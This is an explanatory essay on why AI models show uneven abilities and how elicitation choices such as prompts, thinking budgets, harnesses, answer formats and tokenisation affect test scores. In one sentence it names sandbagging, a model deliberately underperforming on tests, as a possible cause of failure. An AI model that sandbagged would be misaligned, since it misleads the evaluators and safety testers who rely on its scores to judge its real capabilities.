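# Missing Ability or Poor Elicitation? Explaining the Uneven Capabilities of AI Models

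## Why do uneven abilities raise a question about how models are tested?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solve advanced mathematics problems that few people could attempt, yet fail at some tasks that most people find easy. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A model may fail an easy-looking task because it lacks the ability, or because something about the test, such as the wording of the instructions or the required form of the answer, kept it from showing an ability it has.

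The same AI model can do well on hard mathematics and very badly at looking closely at pictures. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, correctly answered 88% of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered about 75% (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on a visual benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule). Its 85 items include following a rope through its crossings and counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three human participants averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved nine items and Fable 5 solved three.

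Each model received the question and the picture in a single message, had no tools, and scored a point only if its final answer matched the key exactly. Letting the models reason more before answering barely helped. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the same pictures to coding agents, which are models that write and run their own programs, accuracy rose to between 24.7% and 50.6%. So at least part of the original gap depended on the test conditions. People averaged 96.1%, so it is unlikely that many of the items were unsolvable or had wrong answer keys, but the human scores don't show how much of the remaining gap is a missing ability.

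### Where the idea of jaggedness comes from

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec described an uneven pattern in computers' abilities, noting that they needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for basic perception. The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others, who gave management consultants access to GPT-4 and described what they found as a "jagged technological frontier". Gupta's *A Gold-Medal Mathematician That Can't Read a Clock* reports that the experiment involved 758 consultants, and that on tasks inside the frontier, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a task the experimenters had designed to fall outside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so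 the figures are weak evidence about current models, but the finding that the frontier did not follow what people find hard is still relevant.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for the models themselves (Gans, 2026, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*). *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes a similar idea from philosophy, "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others.

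In January 2026, a group at Google DeepMind published a more careful definition. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines jaggedness relative to people and proposes a numerical index of it. Humans have uneven skills too, so the baseline is the typical profile of a human population, and a model is jagged only to the extent that its own profile departs from it. A model that was worse than people at everything by the same margin would count as smooth. Jaggedness in this sense doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with the model, or explain why it has a particular weak spot.

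Users are most surprised that a model can do well at one task and badly at a very similar one. Among people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this inference fails for AI. Its example is a school arithmetic problem about a boy picking kiwis. Researchers at Apple added to it the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were rather small. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with such additions.

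Gans offers a simple economic model of why this might happen. Suppose a language model has learned scattered points in a space of tasks and guesses in between, so it is reliable near those points and unreliable in the middle of the gaps. Gans compares this to a bridge, with the learned points as pylons and spans that alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Users therefore meet the weak regions more often than a plain average over the gaps suggests. If a bigger model doubles the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and general performance improves, but the relative unevenness stays the same because the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans.

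When a model solves a problem but fails after a small change of wording, it may lack the ability to solve the reworded version. It could also have that ability but be thrown off by the new wording. Both explanations fit the same observation, so further experiments are needed to decide between them.

Newer models have made the matter harder to judge. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick, reports that with Claude Fable 5.2 jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors". Zhang and colleagues tested the earlier Fable 5, so their results don't directly contradict him. Mollick asked the model to rebuild a famously difficult literature course as a website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second looked like a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but identified none of them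 on its own. He wonders whether the cause was a difference in taste, his failure to specify what he wanted, or a weakness in the AI, and says it is sometimes hard to tell.

### What testers can change without changing the model

Training leaves a language model with a fixed set of internal numbers, called weights. Its output also depends a good deal on the input people give it and the setup they run it in. *Elicitation* is everything people do to get a trained model to show what it can do.

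The most familiar means is the *prompt*, the text that the model receives. It contains the question, any instructions, and often worked examples or a description of the answer's format. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The *thinking budget* is the amount of this reasoning that the tester allows, and AI companies commonly offer it in levels with names like "high" and "max".

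A *scaffold*, or harness, is software around the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as code that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and tracks the state of the task. The scaffold runs the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing, so that nobody has to steer each step.

The harness a model runs in can greatly affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an AI system has to work out the goal and workings of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward whatever notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. The two runs also used different thinking budgets, though the higher score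 came from the lower setting and cost less ($19,000 against $26,000). Anyone who saw only the first score might have concluded that Astra lacked an ability the benchmark requires.

*Fine-tuning* means training the model further, usually on a comparatively small set of examples. Because this changes the model's weights, it doesn't fit neatly among elicitation methods. A little fine-tuning may only teach the model the expected form of answer, while a lot may teach it the task itself. For this reason, only light fine-tuning counts as elicitation, though there is no sharp line between light and heavy fine-tuning.

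The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score in a default setup and its best score under a stated set of elicitation methods and budget. The methods and budget must be stated because someone can always try another prompt. Tools complicate this further, because when a coding agent traces the rope in a picture by running a program, the result could be credited to the model or to the whole system of model and software. Morris and colleagues therefore distinguish jaggedness at the "model layer" from jaggedness at the "system layer", and note that people also do better with calculators and search engines.

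### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists dealt with a similar problem long before language models existed. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, the knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate the verb. People also struggle to follow sentences with several nested clauses because their working memory is limited. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks knowledge of the language.

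*Just aware enough* (2026) points out, in discussing how to evaluate artificial systems, that performance can understate or overstate ability. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because she panics, and one who knows none of it may pass by copying from his neighbour.

Like a student who copies, a model can pass a test without having the skill it is meant to measure. The Yale Review describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, partly by checking for a ruler, since doctors' pictures of malignant lesions more often included one. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which GPT-3.5 scored higher on two tests of logical reasoning when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning. Evidently the model could reach the right answers in other ways, so a good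 score on those tests was weak evidence of logical reasoning.

Firestone is mainly concerned with the student who panics. He argues that people who compare humans with machines should borrow a method from the study of infants and animals. They should find whatever might be obstructing performance, remove it, and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor motor control. So psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects floated without support. The babies stared longer at those objects, as if surprised, which showed that they had understood gravity even though they dropped their toys.

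The same method can confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone writes that, with the obvious obstruction removed, we might feel safer concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. That conclusion is still tentative, since another obstruction might have gone unnoticed.

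Firestone wrote mainly about programs that classify images, and he uses "competence" to mean a system's internal knowledge. For language models, it is enough to define competence as a model's capacity to meet the standard of a task under suitable conditions, whether or not a given test shows it. Performance is how well the model does in one particular test setup. Neither term implies that the model understands anything. This definition of competence depends heavily on which conditions count as suitable, and people disagree about that.

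### The possible explanations of a failed test

One explanation is *genuine absence*. The model lacks the ability, and no elicitation short of teaching it the task would bring success.

Another is *poor elicitation*, where the model has the ability but an *auxiliary factor* got in the way. An auxiliary factor affects the test score but isn't part of the ability the test is meant to measure. Software around the model can be one. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the testers counted refusals by its safeguards as failures, its score fell to 55.56% and its rank fell from second to 94th, though its knowledge of science was presumably the same.

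The problem may also be a *test fault*, a defect in the test such as an unsolvable item or a grader that rejects correct answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in several well-known benchmarks, at rates from 2% in one mathematics set to 42% in GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems.

Finally, a model may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

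One low score can have several of these causes at once. *Chronological Blindness* (2026) tested how well models that process images judge time, and found that some could not produce an answer in the required format. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, used the right format on every item of one task but still scored zero when asked directly, apparently because it had not connected what it saw with the task's six time categories. Prompts that drew attention to temporal cues partly fixed this, but even with them the best of the openly available models reached about 0.40, against 0.89 for people. Fine-tuning closed some of the remaining gap, and the study attributes a substantial part of the rest to real limits in how the models represent time. That is a reasonable guess, but the gap that remains after a few prompting strategies also depends on which strategies the researchers tried.

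### Why the explanation matters

Not everyone needs to know which explanation is right. A company that uses a model with one setup cares whether that setup works, and Gupta is right that reliability is a property of a system paired with a task. If the system fails at the company's task, it helps little that the model could have done it with a better scaffold.

The cause of a failure matters much more to anyone who cites it as evidence about AI in general. Suppose a forecaster argues that models are far from replacing some profession because they fail at one of its basic tasks. If the ability is absent, the failure should last until someone trains a model that has it. If the elicitation was poor, a different prompt could fix the failure next week without any change to the model. If the test was faulty, the failure isn't evidence about the model at all. Mistaking poor elicitation for a missing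 ability can do more harm in safety testing, where a developer may conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous when it can.

Poor elicitation can also become too convenient an explanation. Nobody can try every prompt and scaffold, so someone defending a model could blame any failure on elicitation unless they say what evidence would count against that explanation.

Both problems arise in a dispute about AI safety. The *asymmetry thesis* is the claim that as AI systems grow more able, their capabilities generalise to new situations further than their alignment (roughly, their tendency to act as people intend) does. Critics can point to models' uneven abilities as a sign that capabilities don't generalise so well either, but the strength of that objection depends on why the models failed.

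## When does a model count as having an ability it does not show?

To blame a failed test on poor elicitation is to claim that the model could have done the task. Philosophers have long studied this use of "could", mostly as it applies to people. They distinguish a generic ability, which someone has in general, from a specific ability to do something on a given occasion. A baseball player may have the generic ability to hit home runs even though she is about to miss the next pitch. *Just aware enough* applies the same distinction to artificial systems. The claim that the model could have done the task concerns a generic ability, so one failed test doesn't refute it. Accounts of machine capability try to say what would make such a claim true or false.

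### Capacity under ideal conditions

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's "computational capacity" to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They chose this wording so the term could apply to a machine without implying that it has knowledge. Conditions are less than ideal when an auxiliary factor interferes with performance, as when a student can do a sum on paper but not in her head.

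A model can give right answers without being competent in this sense. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model that looked up every sum in a table of memorised problems would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle a sum missing from the table. A model that had learned a general method of adding would be competent, even if no human adds that way.

Whether a model counts as having an ability depends a good deal on what "ideal conditions" include. A program that ignores its input and picks tokens (words or pieces of words) at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 will produce the right three-token answer about once in a billion attempts. Over a billion attempts, it has a 63% chance of being right at least once. If the ideal conditions include that many attempts and someone to pick out the correct one, the program meets the standard more often than not.

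Millière and Rathkopf could reply that the program's computation has nothing to do with the question, so the program has no capacity that better conditions could reveal. That seems right, but it means testers have to find out how a system arrives at its answers, as well as how many it gets right.

### Success when the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from a simpler view, which they think most practitioners hold: a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions. The word "reliably" excludes the random program, which fails almost every time, but it doesn't exclude coincidence. Suppose a tester writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57", and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without doing any addition, and the tester could write a prompt like this for every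 sum.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a requirement. Roughly, a model has an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". In their sense, which doesn't imply intentions, a model "tries" to add when adding explains its output better than any alternative, such as copying or guessing.

They propose to check this by changing the input. The answer should change if the tester replaces 23 with 24, but not if the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead of "23 + 34". The model instructed to output 57 fails the first check, and the random program fails the second because its output varies whatever the tester does. The tester throws away the outputs that fail, looks for reliable success among the rest, and repeats the procedure under several sets of conditions.

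But if the tester discards everything the random program produces, the program trivially succeeds whenever it tries. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any ability claim where the model tries on only a narrow range of questions. That deals with the random program in practice, but it is a rule of thumb and not part of their definition.

They also raise a harder case. Suppose developers trained a model so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt could get any out of it. Perhaps it would still produce hate speech if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can. To fix this, they suggest considering only actions that are "practically available" to the model, meaning those it has some real probability of performing.

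The two accounts may also disagree about memorisation. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could memorise all their sums. Harding and Sharadin suggest that someone who had memorised every Ming vase could fairly be said to be able to spot forgeries, and the same reasoning would credit the model with two-digit addition. Millière and Rathkopf associate competence with general and flexible computation, which a memorised table of sums lacks even when it is complete. The disagreement hardly matters for most purposes, since few interesting tasks have few enough cases to memorise.

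Neither account specifies exactly how reliable a model has to be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability as a probability of success above some threshold within a computing budget, to separate stable ability from "lucky guesses". The threshold can be anywhere above zero, so someone still has to choose it. Harding and Sharadin think the choice should depend on the ability. If the ability is harmful, a single success may be enough to worry about.

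Other researchers define capability in ways that give different verdicts on the same model:

- *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires good average performance over a range of questions and prompts, and calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out and "absent" if the model needs training to acquire it. A model that succeeds with one prompt in fifty would do badly on the average.
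- In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which draws on the theory of psychological testing, a capability is a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks.
- *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This leaves no room for an ability that the model never shows, only for different results under different protocols.

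*Position* (2025) argues that scores based on different theories of capability are not directly comparable, and asks evaluators to state which theory they are using. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the conditional account, which is the most useful of these accounts for questions about elicitation because it requires testers to vary the conditions and check that the success is not a coincidence.

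### Elicited performance and the elicitation gap

"The model has the ability" is an incomplete claim until someone says how much help the model may have. A simple formula makes this explicit. Let *E* be the set of elicitation methods that the tester permits, *B* the most that the tester may spend, and *s*(*e*) the model's score with method *e*. The elicited performance is the best score that any permitted and affordable method achieves:

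$$P^{*}(E,B)=\max_{e\in E,\ \mathrm{cost}(e)\le B} s(e)$$

With *e*₀ as the default setup, the elicitation gap is then:

$$G(E,B)=P^{*}(E,B)-s(e_0)$$

Taking the maximum follows Harding and Sharadin, who argue that giving every model the same prompt isn't a fair comparison, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. They recommend that testers instead look for the conditions in which each model does best, leaving out those in which it isn't really attempting the task.

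In an invented example, a model has to multiply pairs of eight-digit numbers. It gets 20% right with the default prompt (at a cost of 1 cent per question), 55% with worked examples (2 cents), 70% with step-by-step reasoning (10 cents) and 98% with a tool that runs code (5 cents).

| Permitted methods | Budget per question | Elicited performance | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 10 cents | 20% | 0 points |
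| Default, worked examples | 10 cents | 55% | 35 points |
| Default, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning | 5 cents | 55% | 35 points |
| Default, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning | 10 cents | 70% | 50 points |
| All of these and the code tool | 10 cents | 98% | 78 points |

If the standard is 90% correct, the model can multiply eight-digit numbers with the code tool but, as far as these tests show, not without it. If the standard is 50%, worked examples are enough. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the model "has the ability" because they have different standards or permitted methods in mind.

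Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help partly by getting a model to attempt the right task, while step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it does attempt the task. So some of the rise from 20% to 55% in the example could come from the model attempting the right task instead of, say, giving a rough estimate.

Adding methods or money can never lower the maximum. But testers have to search for that maximum, and the search may go badly. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compares programs that search for better prompts. With a budget of 250 calls to the model, a program called GEPA returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs. With 1,000 calls, it did so in only 5% of runs, and its average score was 4.8 points higher. The paper's own method, BudgetAPO, scored 67.0% with 150 calls and between 65.2% and 66.4% with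 larger budgets up to 400. The best available prompt can't have got worse, so those small drops must come from noise or from the search. The best result a tester finds is therefore an estimate of elicited performance. It is usually too low, but it can be too high if the tester picks the luckiest of many prompts on the same questions used for the final score.

The formula also doesn't define which methods are legitimate. If *E* includes unlimited attempts and a perfect answer-checker, even the random program's score approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

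### When the help does the task

A hint that contains the answer is the clearest case of too much help. Harding and Sharadin's checks detect this, because the model keeps giving the old answer when the question changes but the hint stays the same. Worked examples pass the same test if the model can use them on new questions.

A model's abilities are harder to judge when it uses tools. In the invented example, the model recognises that the problem calls for multiplication, writes the right instruction and reports the result, but the code tool does the multiplying. The model has shown a real ability, often the one a user needs, but not the ability to multiply unaided. The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle raised a similar question about models that write a program to solve it instead of listing the moves.

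Whether a tool does the task for the model depends on which ability is being tested. Millière and Rathkopf discuss letter puzzles in which a model sees that ABC becomes ABE and has to change MNO in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzle used a reordered alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the reordered version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do unreliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. A tool that counts would do the whole task in a test of counting, but in a test of analogical reasoning the model still has to find the analogy.

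*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, defines a model's "natural capability" as its success rate without help and its "intrinsic capability" as its success rate when the tester correctly supplies the prerequisite steps. Suppose the task is to say which of two bars in a chart is taller. If the tester supplies both heights, the model only has to compare two numbers. A high score with this help would show that the model can compare them, and a low score without help might come from misreading the chart. The score measures a narrower ability as the tester supplies more steps.

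A scaffold can also supply the plan. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one of the benchmark's environments with a harness that people had built by hand for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar environment. Evidently, much of the model's apparent skill at working out a new game came from the harness, whose builders had already worked out the game.

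Fine-tuning changes the model itself. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes behaviour the model can already produce more likely from training that expands what it can produce. Imitation of examples and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can each do either, so the type of training doesn't show which has happened. A better score doesn't show it either, because accuracy can rise with more data whether the training elicits an ability or teaches one, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as strictly a new model, but they accept that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence about the old one, which is why researchers use light fine-tuning as a test.

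### The model and the system around it

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the tasks an AI system can perform and how competently it performs them. It also gives access to a calculator app as an example of scaffolding that improves a system's arithmetic, so by its definition the calculator would add to what the system can do. Harding and Sharadin focus instead on the model itself, which they take to be the mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and scores every candidate for the next one. They count everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the rule for choosing among the scored tokens, and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens.

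Models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model never receives the separate letters. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) compare this failure to a limit of perception. A model that counts correctly when the letters arrive one by one has the ability to count letters if we treat the tokenizer as a background condition, but it can't count the letters of ordinary text if we treat the tokenizer as part of the model.

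Harding and Sharadin call their boundary "largely conventional". They suggest treating whatever stays the same in every evaluation as part of the model, and they allow that a very complex scaffold may amount to a new model. On this view, the right boundary depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If a filter reliably blocks a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon, the system that the public uses can't provide them, but the model behind the filter still can. A company asking whether its product is safe to sell may care mostly about the whole system, while someone worried that thieves will copy the weights has to evaluate the model alone.

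Others think there is a principled line. The ARC Prize Foundation wants ARC-AGI-3 to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a system built for the task. Its co-founder François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings if they were not developed for the benchmark and every customer can use them.

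He was responding to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that tests should use these settings because people use its models with them. Chollet's rule supports the same conclusion, because the settings contain nothing about the games.

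TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness for Astra's results. On ARC Prize's figures, Astra's score in the standard harness fell as low as 17.5% with smaller thinking budgets, but in the harness that preserved its reasoning it still reached 96.7% with reasoning set to "none". However, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same help. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI ran that test itself on a different set of games, but if the harness were doing the task, the older model should have scored much closer to 100%. It is more likely that the harness removed an obstacle and that, without it, Astra was much better at the games than Sol.

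The purpose-based view seems right about where to draw the boundary, since a filter or a memory setting can reasonably fall on either side of it. But whatever the evaluation is for, if the help already contains the solutions to the particular test items, the score is poor evidence that the system can solve new ones. Testers also need to draw the boundary before they see the scores, or they can move it to get the answer they want. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels the conditions for each. When Astra wrote and ran its own programs in another harness, ARC Prize described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

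## How can a model fail at something it is able to do?

The claim that a model could have passed a test it failed is more believable if someone can say what stopped it. Psychologists know of several reasons why people and animals fail at things they are able to do. An animal may recognise itself in a mirror but not care enough about a mark on its body to rub it off. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language interfere.

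Millière and Rathkopf argue that language models fail for comparable reasons, and they distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor. *Auxiliary task demands* are things a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. *Test-time computational bottlenecks* limit how much a model can compute before it answers. *Mechanistic interference* occurs when a network has learned a process that solves the problem but another process in the network disrupts it. Each explanation makes predictions that a tester can check.

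### Extra demands of the test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can tell that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. The researcher could list both sentences in a prompt and ask the model to reply 1 or 2, depending on which is better English. The model then has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and match its choice to the right number. It could get this wrong even if it always uses "has" and "have" correctly in its own writing.

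The other way is to skip the question. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the researcher can feed in each sentence and multiply the probabilities of its words. (For simplicity, treat each word as one token.) Both sentences begin with "every child", so the ratio of their probabilities depends only on what follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{every child has studied})}{P(\text{every child have studied})}=\frac{P(\text{has}\mid\text{every child})}{P(\text{have}\mid\text{every child})}\times\frac{P(\text{studied}\mid\text{every child has})}{P(\text{studied}\mid\text{every child have})}$$

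The model passes if the ratio is greater than 1.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared pairs of tests like this for four abilities. They took the idea from research on young children, who often fail a complicated version of a task but pass a simpler one. They predicted that extra demands would hurt weaker models most, as they do younger children. They tested 13 openly available models from five families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. All were base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained to follow instructions.

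| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Did the gap shrink significantly in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (number patterns) | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning (trick questions) | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer | No |
| Word prediction | Ask which word comes next, then read off the probability of the right word | Read off its probability straight after the passage | Yes (p = 0.005) |
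| Grammar | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

In the two reasoning tests, the model's probabilities are the same whichever method the researcher uses. For example, a model might give the correct answer a probability of 5%, each of the other listed answers 3%, and some irrelevant continuation 20%. It passes if the researcher compares only the listed answers, but if it has to write an answer, it will probably write something else.

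The models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. The main exception was the Pythia family, whose gap stayed roughly the same across sizes. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because the Pythia models had about a tenth as much training data. They also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training, and its skill at analogies and word prediction showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

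Part of the gap in the reasoning tests may be luck. A weak model that never writes the right digits will still sometimes rank the right option highest by chance. On the trick questions, the small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one but much preferred other answers to both, which is little evidence of hidden reflective reasoning. The grammar and word-prediction results are more convincing because guessing can't explain the gap in either case. Guessing gives 50% on both grammar tests, and the word-prediction tests measure probabilities.

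Removing a test's extra demands is different from making the tested task easier. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the sums harder, while putting the sums into stories means the model must also understand the text. If reading is the obstacle, the model should do better when the tester removes the story and keeps the numbers the same. If it does just as badly, the story wasn't the problem.

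Hu and Frank needed token probabilities, so they couldn't test closed commercial models. Given the trend they found, a demand as simple as replying 1 or 2 probably has little effect on the strongest models of 2026, though more complicated demands may still matter.

### Layout and answer format

A model receives a question's content and layout as a single sequence of tokens. Replacing a colon with a dash changes that sequence, and so changes the calculations inside the network and the probabilities of the possible answers. People know that the dash doesn't matter, but a model has to learn this from training data in which layout often does carry information.

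*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) is the classic measurement of how much a prompt's format affects a model's accuracy. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten equivalent formats that differed only in superficial features, such as the separators, the spacing, the numbering of the options and the capital letters in labels like "Passage" and "Answer". The median difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, extra examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. In their main results, Sclar and colleagues counted an answer as right if the model gave it the highest probability among the valid options, so these differences don't come from answers that a grader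 couldn't read.

Their models are now very old, but newer models show the same effect. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. Three small open models each scored between 18 and 29 points higher with the best character than with the worst. GPT-4o averaged 69.3%, with 78.6% for "@" and an unusually low 33.0% for "?".

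Su and colleagues also found signs that the ability was already there. When they told Qwen2.5-7B which character separated the examples, its score rose by 14.2 points. On a dictionary lookup task, good separators led the network to give more weight to the parts of the examples it needed.

An unusual format can also prevent the grading program from finding the answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) gave four models the same questions in five formats. The average difference between the best and worst format was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 for Phi-4. When told to answer in JSON, a common data format, with no other markup, Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with code-formatting marks. The grader could read only 2.8% of the replies, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%. Mehta also limited every reply to 24 tokens, so some may have been cut off before the answer.

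These two problems have different symptoms. If the grader can't parse the replies, a person who reads them should find correct answers. If the layout has changed which answer the model gives, the replies will be readable but wrong, and the model will get many of the same questions right in another layout. A model that lacks the ability should do badly in every reasonable layout, apart from lucky guesses.

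All the models in these three experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it. But Su and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B was no more robust than the 8B version. The strongest current models may well be more robust than any of these, but testers would be unwise to assume so without trying a few formats.

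### Letters hidden inside tokens

Layout can also change how a tokenizer splits the text. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that one model's score on a set of programming problems ranged from 0% to 34% depending on small formatting changes at the end of the prompt, such as extra line breaks.

Tokenizers usually build their list of tokens from chunks of text that occur often. Consider again a model that receives "strawberry" as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". To the model these are three entries in a numbered list, and nothing about the number for "berry" shows that the chunk contains two r's. To count the r's without spelling out the word, the model must have learned from other text that "str" contains one, "aw" none and "berry" two. Then it has to add them up:

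$$1+0+2=3$$

When counting letters in a word, a model may be able to add but not have learned how a token is spelled, or it may have learned the spelling and still miscount. If it first writes the letters out one at a time, they usually become separate tokens and only the counting remains.

When a test is meant to measure counting, having to recall spellings is an auxiliary task demand in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, because a human reader doesn't face it, but it is part of the ability being tested if the aim is to measure spelling.

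Researchers disagree about how much tokenisation matters. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B. One task was to count the characters in a word. Without a reasoning step, accuracy was 97.7% on English words that formed a single token (43 of 44 answers) and 46.2% on words with six or more tokens. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. Gemma4-31B, for example, counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has ten and which its tokenizer splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

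Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so that fall is weaker evidence than it looks. Larni and colleagues' comparison of English words with random strings is more informative. In five of their six tasks, they matched the lengths of the random strings to those of the English words, but tokenizers split the random strings into smaller chunks, of about 1.9 characters instead of 3.2. Difficulty differed significantly in only 25 of 197 comparisons, but the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Since the random strings had more tokens, the number of tokens can't be what makes English words hard, and the number of letters in each token is a better explanation.

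*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion with older models such as GPT-4o. When models had to count how often a letter appeared in a word, their success had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05 on average) and a stronger one with the length of the word (−0.21) and the correct count (−0.31). Models that make more mistakes when there are more letters to find may simply be bad at counting. But when models had to say where a letter first appeared, they did worse if the letter was inside a long token.

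These results fit together fairly well if tokenisation hides the positions of letters more than their presence. If tokenisation is the obstacle, accuracy should recover when the tester puts spaces between the letters, and among words of equal length, those with longer tokens should be harder. If a model still miscounts spaced letters, it has some other problem.

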